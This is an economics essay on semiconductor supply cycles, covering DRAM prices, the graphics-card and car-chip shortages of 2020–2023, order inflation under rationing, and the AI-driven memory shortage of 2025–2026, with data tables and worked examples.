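Investment figures partly support both sides. The table shows combined spending on semiconductor plant and equipment by NEC, Hitachi, Toshiba and Fujitsu, based on data from *Stylized Facts of Firm-Level Investment Behavior in the Semiconductor Industry* (Parsons, 1999).

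| Year | Investment by the four companies (billion yen) |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 549 |
| 1985 | 334 |
| 1986 | 160 |
| 1987 | 190 |
| 1988 | 315 |
| 1989 | 383 |
| 1990 | 473 |

Investment fell by 71 per cent in two years, and more than half of the drop came in 1985, before the agreement. That fits the ordinary cycle, in which makers stop building during a glut. But investment recovered only weakly in 1987, even though demand was rising, and MITI was pressing companies to restrain output at the time. The figures cover all types of chip, and memory was only about 30 per cent of Japanese production. Parsons finds that Toshiba, the largest DRAM maker, invested a roughly constant share of its output in the late 1980s, while NEC invested a rising share. Parsons leaves open whether the agreement or poor planning caused the shortage.

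Irwin thinks DRAM prices rose mainly because of a surge in demand from computer makers, together with MITI's production cuts. The agreement also set minimum prices for EPROMs, chips that store programs, but EPROM prices did not rise comparably. American companies had never stopped making EPROMs, so Japanese makers had less power over that market. This suggests the minimum prices alone did not cause the DRAM shortage, though demand for EPROMs may also have grown more slowly.

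If the elasticity of demand for DRAM was about −0.2, which is only an assumption, a full 10 per cent cut in output would have raised prices by roughly half, a little less than the increase Irwin reports. The glut of 1985 had probably already made some shortage likely by driving out American makers and stopping investment. MITI's cuts then made the shortage worse, just as demand was recovering.

### Phones and servers outgrow supply

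Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had 95.5 per cent of the DRAM market in the third quarter of 2017, according to figures in DV Hardware. In 2016 they had moved production from PC memory to phone memory because Chinese phone makers were expanding quickly. PC memory became scarce, and other types soon became more expensive too.

TrendForce (2017) expected demand for DRAM to grow by more than 20 per cent that year but output to grow by 19 per cent, compared with 20 to more than 30 per cent in earlier years. Cloud computing was increasing demand for server memory, and makers were avoiding new capacity to keep their profits high. Micron also lost about 50,000 wafers when contamination interrupted production at a factory in Taiwan, according to I-Connect007's *Average Contract Price of PC DRAM Modules Posts Sequential Monthly Gain*.

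Makers can also increase output by shrinking a chip's circuits, so that each wafer holds more memory. In 2018 they were moving to new processes called 1X and 1Y nanometres, but some still had problems with quality and with the share of working chips, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Expects New High in 3Q18* (2018).

Prices rose for nine quarters in a row. The contract price of a 4-gigabyte PC module was just over $25 in January 2017. TrendForce expected PC memory prices to rise by nearly 30 per cent in one quarter at that time. By the third quarter of 2018, the module's price was $34.50, according to TrendForce's *Contract Prices Have Started to Drop in PC DRAM Market This October* (2018). Some of the demand came from stockpiling. DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's memory-price division, reported that in early 2017 server makers were buying ahead of further price rises.

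Phone makers were the first to cut back. TrendForce had expected the average phone to have over 30 per cent more DRAM in 2017 than in 2016. But phones sold less well than their makers had hoped, and the cost of memory was reducing their profits. Major brands cut their production plans and put off restocking from the middle of the last quarter, according to DV Hardware's *DRAMeXchange*. Some held twice their earlier stocks of parts. DRAMeXchange lowered its forecast for the next quarterly rise in phone-memory prices from 5 per cent to 3 per cent.

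In 2018 DRAMeXchange warned that if prices rose further, fewer phone makers would be willing to increase the memory in their models. High prices may have slowed the growth of memory per phone, but they did not stop it. In late 2018 Micron was still shipping over 25 per cent more DRAM per phone than a year earlier, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2019 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*. Price rises were less likely to limit memory in phones than in PCs and servers, because phone memory had the smallest price rise of the three.

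### Cloud companies stop ordering

Server memory had risen most in price because cloud companies kept buying, but then they paused. In January 2019 the main data-centre operators in North America had enough server memory in stock for at least five to six weeks, about double the normal level or more, according to TrendForce's *Server DRAM Contract Prices to Fall by Over 20% QoQ in 1Q19* (2019). Micron said some cloud customers were in a "digestion period" after two years of very strong growth. It believed some had built up extra stocks while prices were rising and were now running them down.

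Suppose a cloud company uses one unit of memory a week and normally keeps enough for three weeks. As prices rise, it raises its stock to six weeks' worth over a 13-week quarter, so it buys 16 units. In the next quarter it goes back to a three-week stock and buys only 10. Its orders fall by 37.5 per cent, although it uses the same amount of memory in both quarters.

TrendForce's figures suggest a similar drop. In the last quarter of 2018, suppliers could deliver 90 per cent of the server memory that customers wanted, and a quarter later they could deliver 120 per cent. If supply grew by 3 per cent between the two quarters, orders must have fallen by about 23 per cent. This calculation is rough because makers can also sell from stock or switch production from other types of memory, but output could not have grown fast enough to explain the change.

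Large data-centre buyers can abruptly pause memory purchases even when their own business is growing. Because they watch the same prices, their stockpiling and cutbacks also tend to coincide. A memory maker that sees only their orders can't easily tell how much of the memory is going into servers and how much is being stockpiled.

The pause soon showed in Micron's results. In the quarter to November 2018, revenue from its computing and networking business, which includes data centres, fell by 17 per cent from the previous quarter. Revenue from phone memory rose by 17 per cent to a record.

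Contract prices then fell quickly. An 8-gigabyte PC module cost $68 in the third quarter of 2018 and $61 in the fourth, and by February 2019 the price was expected to fall below $45, according to TrendForce's *Contract Prices of DRAM Products Projected to Drop by 15% QoQ* (2019). Many customers switched from quarterly to monthly contracts, and some prices fell twice in November, as TrendForce's *Prices for Some Contracts Adjusted Downward Twice in 4Q18* (2018) reported. Buyers had a reason to wait because they expected memory to get cheaper, and lower prices did little to revive sales.

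### Stocks, weaker demand and new output

Consumers were also buying less than makers had expected. Sales of expensive phones were weakening, and graphics card makers needed less memory after demand from cryptocurrency miners collapsed. PC makers could not get enough Intel processors, so they needed less memory too, which was another case of joint demand.

At the same time, new capacity was arriving. DRAM makers were due to invest $38 billion over 2017 and 2018, or $19 billion a year, up from $10 billion in 2016, according to figures from the brokerage Nomura reported by TechPowerUp. As in the cobweb model, makers had expanded when prices were high, and part of the new output reached a weaker market.

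Forecasts for 2019 give a rough idea of how much weaker demand and added output each contributed to the expected glut. Micron lowered its forecast for growth in DRAM demand from about 20 per cent to 16 per cent. TechPowerUp reported that DRAMeXchange expected output to grow by nearly 22 per cent. Micron's downgrade therefore widened the expected gap between supply growth and demand growth from about 2 percentage points to about 6, so weaker demand explains roughly two-thirds of the glut and added output the rest.

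Changes in cloud companies' stocks of DRAM could account for most of that weaker demand. If servers use a third of all DRAM, and their buyers add three weeks' worth to their stocks one year and remove it the next, total purchases of DRAM fall by almost 4 per cent in the second year, about as much as Micron's whole downgrade. The one-third share is an assumption. Micron also blamed phones and the processor shortage, so consumers probably account for some of the 4-point downgrade.

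The pattern of price falls also suggests that servers mattered most. For the first quarter of 2019, TrendForce forecast a drop of nearly 30 per cent for server memory, nearly 25 per cent for PC memory and less than 20 per cent for phone memory. But the price of phone memory had also risen least during the shortage, so it had less far to fall.

New output probably did more to prolong the slump than to start it. In January 2019, TrendForce judged in *A Sharper Price Decline of Nearly 20% Is Expected for 1Q19* (2019) that the main problem was unsold stock from an early seasonal slowdown rather than growth in output. By March, most DRAM makers had about six weeks' stock of their own, according to TrendForce's *First Quarter DRAM Contract Prices See a Rare, Large Down-Correction* (2019). Makers would therefore have plenty to sell even after customers had used up their extra memory.

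TrendForce expected server demand to start recovering in the second quarter of 2019. Cloud companies had mostly bought early and then paused, so they had few missed purchases to make up when they resumed buying. Micron's revenue rose to $5.14 billion in the quarter to November 2019, from $4.87 billion the quarter before, but was still 35 per cent lower than a year earlier (Micron, 2019). Lower memory prices kept revenue down.

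Makers responded to the slump by reducing output in the short term. Micron had already cut its planned investment for the 2019 financial year by about $1.25 billion and lowered its target for growth in DRAM output from about 20 per cent to 15 per cent. But SK hynix announced plans in early 2019 to spend about $107 billion on four new factories, and Samsung continued building a second factory at its Pyeongtaek site.

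## Graphics cards and car chips, 2020 to 2023

Memory makers could raise prices until enough buyers gave up. Graphics cards and cars also ran short during the pandemic, but their list prices rose far too little to clear the market, so buyers had to queue, pay a reseller, or hope a supplier would choose them.

### Gamers against miners

A graphics card draws the images in video games. Until September 2022, people known as miners could also use one to earn Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that rewarded them for solving puzzles with their computers. Peddie reports in *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales* that the price of Ethereum rose from $240 to a peak of $4,000 in the year to May 2021. Miners then competed for cards with gamers, many of whom were stuck at home.

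The table compares list prices for four cards from Nvidia, the largest designer of graphics chips, with their average prices on eBay. The list prices come from Driscoll (2021), who tracked resales, and the eBay prices from Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023).

| Card | List price | eBay, March 2021 | eBay, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | $399 | $1,320 | $424 |
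| RTX 3070 | $499 | $1,381 | $463 |
| RTX 3080 | $699 | $2,246 | $665 |
| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | $3,063 | $957 |

Mining income explains why some buyers would pay three times the list price for a graphics card, which few gamers could justify. Tom's Hardware calculated that in early 2021 an RTX 3080 earned about $8.84 a day after electricity costs. At that rate, a miner would recover the list price in 79 days or the eBay price in 232, and would still own the card.

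Peddie estimated that miners and speculators took about a quarter of the mid-range and high-end cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021, or 700,000 cards. He assumed that miners buy cards without buying PCs, and so attributed any unusual rise in the number of cards sold per PC to them. This method misses gamers who mined in their spare time, and counts gamers who put a new card in an old PC as miners. The estimate may well be too low, because about 20 million cards were mining Ethereum by September 2022, according to Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), and miners buying 700,000 a quarter would have needed about seven years to collect that many.

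### What resale changes

Suppose a shop has 100 graphics cards priced at $700 each. Eighty miners would each pay up to $2,000 for a card, and 120 gamers have limits spread evenly between $700 and $1,900. If the shop holds a lottery, miners get about 40 cards and gamers about 60.

If the winners can resell their cards, the resale price settles at $1,700, because at that price all 80 miners and the 20 keenest gamers want a card. About 50 of the gamers who won the lottery would rather have $1,700, so they sell. Miners end up with 80 cards and gamers with 20, the same split as if the shop had charged $1,700 from the start. But the extra $1,000 a card goes to the resellers instead of the shop and the manufacturer.

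Many of the first buyers wanted cards only to resell, and used bots to search shops' websites and buy new stock within moments. Driscoll counted about 49,600 of Nvidia's latest cards resold on eBay and StockX by early 2021, for $61.5 million. The resellers made an estimated profit of $15.2 million, and the resale sites and payment companies took another $6.8 million. Most resellers were small, and over a third had sold only one or two cards.

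The industry shipped an average of about 12 million cards per quarter in 2021, so only a small fraction were resold on these two websites. Resale prices therefore show what the most determined buyers would pay rather than what most people paid. The average card sold for $1,056 that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Maintains Dominance as Sales of Graphics Cards Hit All-Time Low*.

Shops and manufacturers tried to steer cards towards gamers. The retailer Best Buy made customers come to its shops and sold them one card each. Nvidia slowed mining on its gaming cards and sold miners a separate product that could not run a display. These measures did not protect Nvidia from a crash like the one after an earlier mining boom in 2018, although Peddie had predicted in 2021 that they would.

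### The glut of 2022

Mining became less profitable as the price of Ethereum fell and more people mined. Tom's Hardware found that by the end of 2021 an RTX 3090 earned less than $6 a day, so a card bought at the average December eBay price of $2,918 would need at least 486 days to pay for itself. Ethereum's developers had long planned to switch to a system that did not need graphics cards, and they did so less than nine months later. Even at a steady $6 a day, the card would have earned only about $1,550 by then.

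In June 2022 average eBay prices for current cards fell by 17 per cent in a month, and 14 of the 21 models were selling below list price, according to Tom's Hardware. Ethereum made the switch, called the Merge, in mid-September. The RTX 3090 had already lost two-thirds of its December price by August. It lost another 13 per cent in September, when its average price was $834. Buyers had anticipated the end of mining and were also waiting for Nvidia's next generation of cards.

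Manufacturers had planned for demand to last. In 2021 Peddie warned them against believing that "suddenly 100s of millions of new users have appeared" (quoted in HotHardware, *GPU Shipments Skyrocketed In Q1 2021 Amid Red Hot PC Demand*, 2021). Card shipments fell from 10.35 million in the second quarter of 2022 to 6.9 million in the third, when most suppliers had too much stock (Dow, *Add-in board unit sales continue to slide in Q3*, 2022).

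Nvidia's gaming revenue fell by 44 per cent in the quarter to July 2022. The company expected $1.32 billion of charges, mostly for stock it no longer thought it could sell, and deliberately shipped less to its partners (Nvidia, 2022). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, blamed the economy. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA posts revenue of $6.7B* (2022) noted that Nvidia did not estimate how much of the fall came from cryptocurrency mining. The economy probably wasn't the only cause, since miners were buying fewer new cards and selling used ones to the gamers Nvidia hoped to reach.

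### How many gamers returned

The table shows worldwide shipments of desktop graphics cards, as estimated by Peddie's research firm. The 2023 figure is from *AMD grabs GPU market share from Nvidia*, and the last two are from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia dominates gaming GPU market with 95 percent share* (2026).

| Year | Cards shipped (million) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 42 |
| 2021 | 49 |
| 2022 | 38 |
| 2023 | 31 |
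| 2024 | 35 |
| 2025 | 44 |

If miners and speculators took a quarter of all cards in 2021, everyone else got about 37 million. That is 5 million fewer than the whole market bought in 2020, a rough estimate of the purchases gamers deferred or gave up. The true number could be higher, because lockdowns had increased demand, or lower, because miners were already buying cards in 2020.

Shipments then fell for two years, with no sign of catch-up purchases. But gamers could buy the cards that miners no longer needed, and used cards do not count as shipments. A quarter of the 20 million mining cards would be enough to cover all 5 million missing purchases. Most of the gamers who waited may therefore have eventually got a card, while Nvidia and its rival AMD lost the sales.

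Other gamers settled for older cards. Driscoll found that resale prices for several earlier generations rose by 33 to 100 per cent after Nvidia launched the RTX 30 series in late 2020. These cards came from other owners or dwindling stock, so buying them did little to increase the number of people with a card. Switching to a console or gaming laptop was also difficult. Resellers were buying consoles, and miners were buying laptops, according to Wccftech's *Over 14,000 NVIDIA GPUs Have Been Sold On eBay This Year Alone*. Nobody seems to have counted how many gamers switched.

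The recovery in 2025 came mainly from Nvidia's new RTX 50 series. Some of its buyers may have been waiting since 2021, but after four years they would have been due for a new card anyway.

### How carmakers lost their place

When the pandemic closed car factories in the spring of 2020, carmakers expected a long slump and cancelled orders for chips. Chip makers gave the capacity to makers of PCs, phones and consoles, which people working and studying at home were buying in large numbers. Car sales recovered within months. But the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC said its car customers were still cutting orders in the third quarter of 2020 and came back only in the fourth, when its factories were already full.

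Carmakers had little influence over chip manufacturers. Car chips brought in about 3 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2020, compared with almost half for smartphone chips. A new order took four to six months to fill, even once it had a place in the queue. Many car chips use old manufacturing processes, and few companies wanted to build new factories for those processes. A winter storm in Texas and a fire at a factory owned by Renesas, a large Japanese supplier of car chips, reduced supply further in early 2021.

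Toyota coped better at first. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan cut off its supplies, it had asked suppliers to keep up to six months' worth of chips in stock. In 2021 it sold more vehicles in the United States than General Motors, which had led the market since 1931. But Toyota still had to cut its planned production for September 2021 by 40 per cent.

The research firm S&P Global Mobility estimated that carmakers failed to build about 9.5 million vehicles in 2021 because they lacked chips, and another 3 million in 2022. The consultancy AlixPartners had put the 2021 figure at 7.7 million.

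### When a $10 part stops a car

A modern car contains a thousand or more chips, and the factory needs every one. If a model uses 200 types of chip and each is available on 99.5 per cent of days, the factory has all of them on only 37 per cent of days, assuming the shortages are unrelated.

Suppose a $30,000 car needs a $10 controller, and supply of the controller falls by 10 per cent. Carmakers can build only 90 cars for every 100 they planned, so they need 10 per cent fewer engines, seats, tyres and other chips, even though none of those parts is scarce. If the elasticity of demand for cars is −1, the price of a car has to rise by roughly 10 per cent, or $3,000, to cut demand to 90. If the other parts cost the same, carmakers could pay up to about $3,000 more for each controller, an increase of 300 times its normal price.

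Some brokers charged many times the normal price for small batches of chips. But the large chip makers raised their contract prices by much less and chose which customers to supply, so most of the extra money that car buyers paid went to carmakers and dealers. According to the car-shopping website Edmunds, 82 per cent of Americans who bought a new car in January 2022 paid more than the list price, up from less than 3 per cent a year earlier. GM made a record operating profit in 2021, although it sold 13 per cent fewer vehicles in the United States than in 2020.

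Carmakers saved chips for their most profitable vehicles, especially large pickups and sport-utility vehicles, so buyers of small, cheap cars had less choice. They also left out features such as heated seats, or parked unfinished vehicles until the missing chips arrived. GM had about 95,000 of these in mid-2022.

### Old cars and used cars

Most people who could not get a new car already had a car and kept driving it. Others competed for used cars, whose prices in the United States rose by about 40 per cent in the year to January 2022. As with graphics cards, buying a used one left one fewer for other buyers, so it did not reduce the overall shortage. The sales figures below are from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, and the vehicle ages are from S&P Global Mobility.

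| Year | New cars and light trucks sold in the US (million) | Average age of those on the road (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 17.0 | 11.8 |
| 2020 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| 2021 | 15.0 | 12.1 |
| 2022 | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| 2023 | 15.5 | 12.5 |
| 2024 | 15.9 | 12.6 |

Americans bought about 10 million fewer vehicles from 2020 through 2024 than they would have at a rate of 17 million a year. The pandemic caused most of the loss in 2020, and higher interest rates discouraged buyers starting in 2022. Sales recovered when chips became available, but they did not exceed their old level in any of these years, so buyers had made up few of the missing purchases by the end of 2024.

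Many of the car buyers lost during the shortage may still return. The average age of vehicles was rising by about a tenth of a year annually before the shortage, but it rose almost twice as fast after 2020. Old cars eventually wear out, so part of the increase probably represents deferred purchases. The rest is a lasting loss of sales if owners have learned to keep their cars for longer.

### Why shortages inflate orders

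Carmakers suffered because they had ordered too few chips, but once a shortage has begun, buyers have a reason to order more than they need. Chip makers often divide scarce output in proportion to orders, so a customer that needs 80 chips and expects to get half of its order will ask for 160.

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, showed that inflating orders in a shortage can be rational. In their model, several retailers order before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce. Without rationing, each retailer would choose the order that balances the risk of unsold stock against the risk of lost sales. If supply may be rationed, each has a reason to order more, because a larger order brings a larger share.

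In a simplified version, two customers each need 80 chips. The manufacturer will have either 100 chips or plenty, and *q* is the chance that it has only 100. Each missing chip costs a customer $80 in lost profit, and each surplus chip costs $10. If both customers order *z* chips and there is a shortage, ordering one more brings about 25/z of a chip. The expected gain is q × 80 × 25/z, and the expected cost is (1 − q) × 10. They are equal when:

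z = 200q / (1 − q)

If the formula gives less than 80, customers simply order the 80 they need.

| Chance of a shortage | Each customer orders | Total orders | Each receives in a shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 160 | 50 |
| 33% | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| 50% | 200 | 400 | 50 |
| 67% | 400 | 800 | 50 |

The customers need 160 chips in every row. Neither gains by ordering more, because the other does the same. If the chance of a shortage drops from 50 to 20 per cent, orders fall by 60 per cent, although the customers' needs have not changed. Letting customers cancel increases orders further. If it halves the cost of a surplus chip to $5, the orders given by the formula double.

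Ordering from several suppliers at once has a similar effect. In a companion article, *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, Lee and colleagues describe how computer makers in the 1980s placed DRAM orders with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first and cancelled the rest. They also describe how Hewlett-Packard rationed a popular laser printer and could not tell real orders from inflated ones. By the time the rationing ended and many resellers cancelled, the company had spent millions of dollars on capacity and stock it did not need.

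It is hard to measure how common this is. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* examined 3,251 products in a supply chain with 73 stores, and found that stores rushed to build up stocks when supplies upstream were low. Deliveries from suppliers varied more than sales to customers, which is known as the bullwhip effect, and these rushes increased the study's measures of it by 6 to 19 per cent. A worldwide shortage lasting years could easily have a larger effect than such everyday shortages.

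### Cisco's write-down

Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic, had more orders than it could fill for most of 2000. Tired of waiting, customers ordered the same equipment from more than one distributor, according to MHL News' *Invisible Duplicate Orders Impact Sales Forecasts*. Cisco stockpiled components and helped its manufacturers buy more. In early 2001, as the dotcom boom ended, new orders largely stopped and customers cancelled the duplicates. Cisco's revenue fell by about 30 per cent in one quarter, according to eWEEK's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall* (2001).

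Cisco took a charge of $2.25 billion for excess stock and purchase commitments, which it attributed to a sudden drop in demand after it had built up parts that were hard to get. By July it had settled some of its commitments to suppliers for about $200 million, $129 million less than it had set aside. It had also scrapped $105 million of stock and found a use for only $49 million (Cisco, 2001).

Armony and Plambeck (2005) argue in *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment* that the downturn was only part of the cause of Cisco's loss. In their model, a manufacturer sells through two distributors and doesn't know that some customers order from both. It counts the duplicates as real demand, so it overestimates its future sales. When customers cancel the duplicates, it thinks it lost those sales by making people wait, and concludes that it needs more capacity.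 These mistakes can make it invest too little in the short term, but in the long run it builds too much capacity, 20 per cent too much in one example. Plambeck calls the model "not very realistic", and it can't be used to estimate how much of Cisco's loss came from duplicates.

Chip makers have made similar mistakes. When Intel ran short of Pentium III processors in late 1999, it planned a new factory. The next year, it warned that revenue would be lower than expected, partly because large customers had cancelled orders. *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (Goncalves, 2002) lists this shortage among several that inflated demand.

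Suppliers can discourage inflated orders by dividing scarce goods according to what each customer bought in the past, as GM does with its dealers. A larger order then brings no advantage, though growing customers get too little. Suppliers can also limit how far customers can change their orders. Lee and colleagues describe contracts under which a buyer forecasts its needs 18 weeks ahead, may change the forecast by up to 30 per cent and later by up to 15 per cent, and then has to buy what it asked for.

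In February 2021, the American chip maker Microchip began giving priority to customers who placed a year's worth of orders that they could not cancel. This discouraged duplicate orders, but customers who feared running out could still commit to more than they needed. Many ended up with too many chips. Partly because of this and partly because demand from industrial customers was weak, Microchip's revenue fell from $8.4 billion in the year to March 2023 to $4.4 billion two years later.

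## Phones and PCs in the memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

During the pandemic, the large makers of car chips raised their contract prices only modestly and chose which customers to supply. Memory makers, which had heavy orders from AI companies, raised theirs about fivefold in a year. Phone and PC makers delayed the largest drop in shipments for two quarters by shipping early and using up stocks. In the third quarter of 2026, they shipped about a fifth fewer devices than a year earlier.

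### Memory prices from late 2025

The table shows how contract prices changed from one quarter to the next, according to TrendForce. Conventional DRAM means all DRAM except HBM. The last column is a DRAM price index that starts at 100 in the third quarter of 2025 and changes each quarter by the midpoint of the DRAM range.

| Quarter | Conventional DRAM | NAND flash | DRAM price level |
|---|---|---|---|
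| October–December 2025 | +45–50% | n/a | 148 |
| January–March 2026 | +93–98% | +55–60% | 288 |
| April–June 2026 | +58–63% | +70–75% | 463 |
| July–September 2026 | +13–18% | +13–18% | 535 |
| October–December 2026 | +10–15% | +15–20% | 601 |

TrendForce reported the first two DRAM rises after the quarter had ended, in I-Connect007 and in *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). The others are estimates or forecasts from TrendForce in February, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), and Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

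TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that the contract price of one common 16-gigabit DRAM chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. It also cites the research firm Counterpoint, which found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, although makers had shipped only about 4 per cent more bits. The average price per bit must therefore have risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level. That average includes HBM, whose contract prices fell in 2026.

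Phone makers faced some of the steepest price increases. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) estimated that the price of an older type of phone memory would rise by at least 70 to 75 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, well above the average for conventional DRAM. In the shortage of 2016 to 2018, phone memory prices had risen least. This time, cloud companies readily accepted higher prices, and TrendForce found that other customers followed to keep their allocation.

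Memory prices rose more slowly in the second half of 2026. According to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), TrendForce attributed the slowdown to phone and PC makers being close to the most they could pay, and to price ceilings in long-term agreements, which covered nearly half of the memory that customers bought. Demand destruction was therefore helping the price ceilings slow the increases by then, but it did not bring prices down. In October the price of one benchmark NAND flash chip stayed flat after 21 months of increases, TechRadar reported. TrendForce nevertheless expected DRAM prices to rise faster again in early 2027.

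### IDC's forecasts and actual shipments

IDC repeatedly underestimated the effect on phones and PCs. The table shows its forecasts for annual shipments.

| Date of forecast | Phones, 2026 | Phones, 2027 | PCs, 2026 | PCs, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −0.9% | n/a | −2.4% | n/a |
| December 2025, pessimistic scenario | −5.2% | n/a | −8.9% | n/a |
| February 2026 | −12.9% | +1.9% | −11.3% | Flat |
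| May 2026 | −13.9% | −1.1% | n/a | n/a |
| August 2026 | −16.7% | About −3% | n/a | n/a |
| December 2026 | −14.0% | −12.6% | −13.9% | −11.2% |

The November figure for phones is from Reuters' *IDC sees global smartphone shipments dipping in 2026 as memory costs bite* (2025). IDC published the pessimistic scenarios in December 2025 without changing its official forecast. Ten weeks later, IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) described the outlook as already worse than those scenarios. The May forecast is from IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (2026), and the August one is from Popal, Jeronimo and Reith's *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (2026). Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026) reports the December forecasts and adds that IDC had cut 72 million phones from its 2027 forecast since August.

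IDC's forecasts from February onwards were roughly right about 2026 but badly wrong about 2027. Its February percentages imply about 1.12 billion phones in 2027, but by December it expected 953 million. It had at first assumed that memory prices would stabilise by mid-2027. The IEA made a similar mistake that year about how long the oil shortage would last.

IDC raised its 2026 phone forecast by about 35 million phones between August and December. It cut about twice as many from its 2027 forecast, so at most half of that cut was a decline shifted from 2026, and the rest was new.

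Actual shipments fell slowly and then all at once.

| Quarter of 2026 | Phones shipped (million) | Phones, change on a year earlier | PCs, change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 289.7 | −4.1% | n/a |
| April–June | 276.3 | −7.4% | −3.8% |
| July–September | 255.3 | −22.0% | −20.1% |

These are IDC's figures. The phone figures come from Popal, Scarsella and colleagues' *Samsung and Apple Grew in Q1 2026* (2026), IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) and IDC's October release. The PC figures come from Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite*. A rival firm, Omdia, counted 254.7 million phones in the third quarter, 20 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*. IDC's forecast for the whole of 2026 implies about 269 million phones in the last quarter,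 which would be about 21 per cent fewer than a year earlier.

DRAM had almost tripled in price by March, but the drop in shipments was delayed because makers had rushed devices to shops before their costs went up and some consumers had bought early. Popal, Kaur and colleagues (2026) attribute Apple's record second quarter partly to fear of coming price rises. Some of the buyers missing in the third quarter had therefore already bought. Phone shipments for the three quarters combined, a total unaffected by purchases moving between them, were about 11 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025.

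IDC had also expected large makers to gain at the expense of small ones, because large makers can commit to bigger orders and get better terms. This happened with phones. Omdia found that in the third quarter Apple's shipments held steady and Samsung's fell by 5 per cent, while those of the Chinese makers Xiaomi and OPPO fell by 29 and 39 per cent. But the three largest PC makers, which usually sell around three-fifths of all PCs, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the decline in PCs that quarter (11.6 million of 15.8 million).

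### An elasticity from the forecasts

In February 2026, Gartner (2026) forecast that the combined price of DRAM and solid-state drives would rise by 130 per cent by the end of the year. It expected this to raise PC prices by 17 per cent and reduce PC shipments by 10.4 per cent, and to raise phone prices by 13 per cent and reduce phone shipments by 8.4 per cent. Dividing the change in shipments by the change in price gives an elasticity of −0.61 for PCs and −0.65 for phones. Relative to the price of memory, the elasticities are −0.08 and −0.06, which are smaller because memory is only one part of each device.

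The same division works for IDC's forecasts, but the results vary widely.

| Forecast | Average price | Shipments | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, February 2026: PCs in 2026 | +17% | −10.4% | −0.61 |
| Gartner, February 2026: phones in 2026 | +13% | −8.4% | −0.65 |
| IDC, February 2026: phones in 2026 | +14% | −12.9% | −0.92 |
| IDC, August 2026: phones in 2026 | +27.6% | −16.7% | −0.61 |
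| IDC, December 2026: phones in 2026 | +28.7% | −14.0% | −0.49 |
| IDC, December 2026: phones in 2027 | +16.5% | −12.6% | −0.76 |
| IDC, December 2026: PCs in 2027 | +15.7% | −11.2% | −0.71 |

For the same phones in the same year, the implied elasticity nearly halved between February and December. All of these numbers are between 0 and −1, which suggests that demand for devices is inelastic, but they are not good evidence for much more than that. Forecasts mostly reflect what analysts assumed about buyers, so using them to measure how buyers behave is partly circular.

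The PC figures also start from an unusual year. Microsoft ended normal support for Windows 10 in October 2025, and many organisations replaced old PCs before then. Early that year, IDC (2025) expected these replacements to bring double-digit growth in Japan, followed by slower growth afterwards. People who bought a PC in 2025 had little reason to buy another in 2026 at any price. If PC shipments would have fallen by 2.4 per cent anyway, as IDC forecast in November, only 8 points of Gartner's 10.4 per cent fall can be attributed to higher prices, and the elasticity shrinks to −0.47. This correction is uncertain because IDC's November forecast already allowed for some of the memory shortage.

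Part of the fall in shipments in 2026 came from the shortage of memory chips itself rather than from buyers' sensitivity to price. Suppose a maker planned to sell 100 phones but can get memory for only 90. If it raises the price until exactly 90 people want one, dividing the fall in sales by the rise in price still measures how buyers respond. If it keeps the price the same, ten customers can't get a phone, and sales fall by 10 per cent without any change in price. In 2026 makers raised prices but also left some demand unmet.

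Average prices can also overstate how much more buyers pay for the same phone. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that when cheap models disappear, the average rises even if every remaining phone costs the same as before.

### Refusing to buy or unable to supply

If buyers were refusing to pay higher prices, unsold phones would pile up in shops, discounts would spread, and makers would turn down memory they could have bought. If makers could not get chips, shops would run out, delivery times would lengthen, and resellers would charge more than the list price, as they did for graphics cards in 2021. Shipments would fall in both cases, so shipment figures alone cannot distinguish them. The most useful evidence would be weekly shop sales and stocks for each model, and the amount of memory each maker ordered and received.

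In the first half of 2026, most of the evidence suggested that short supply was holding back phone and PC shipments. TrendForce found in February that PC makers could not get all the DRAM they wanted. In April, its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) described constrained supplies for second-tier phone brands, and Popal and colleagues blamed the fall in phone shipments on both limited supply and high prices.

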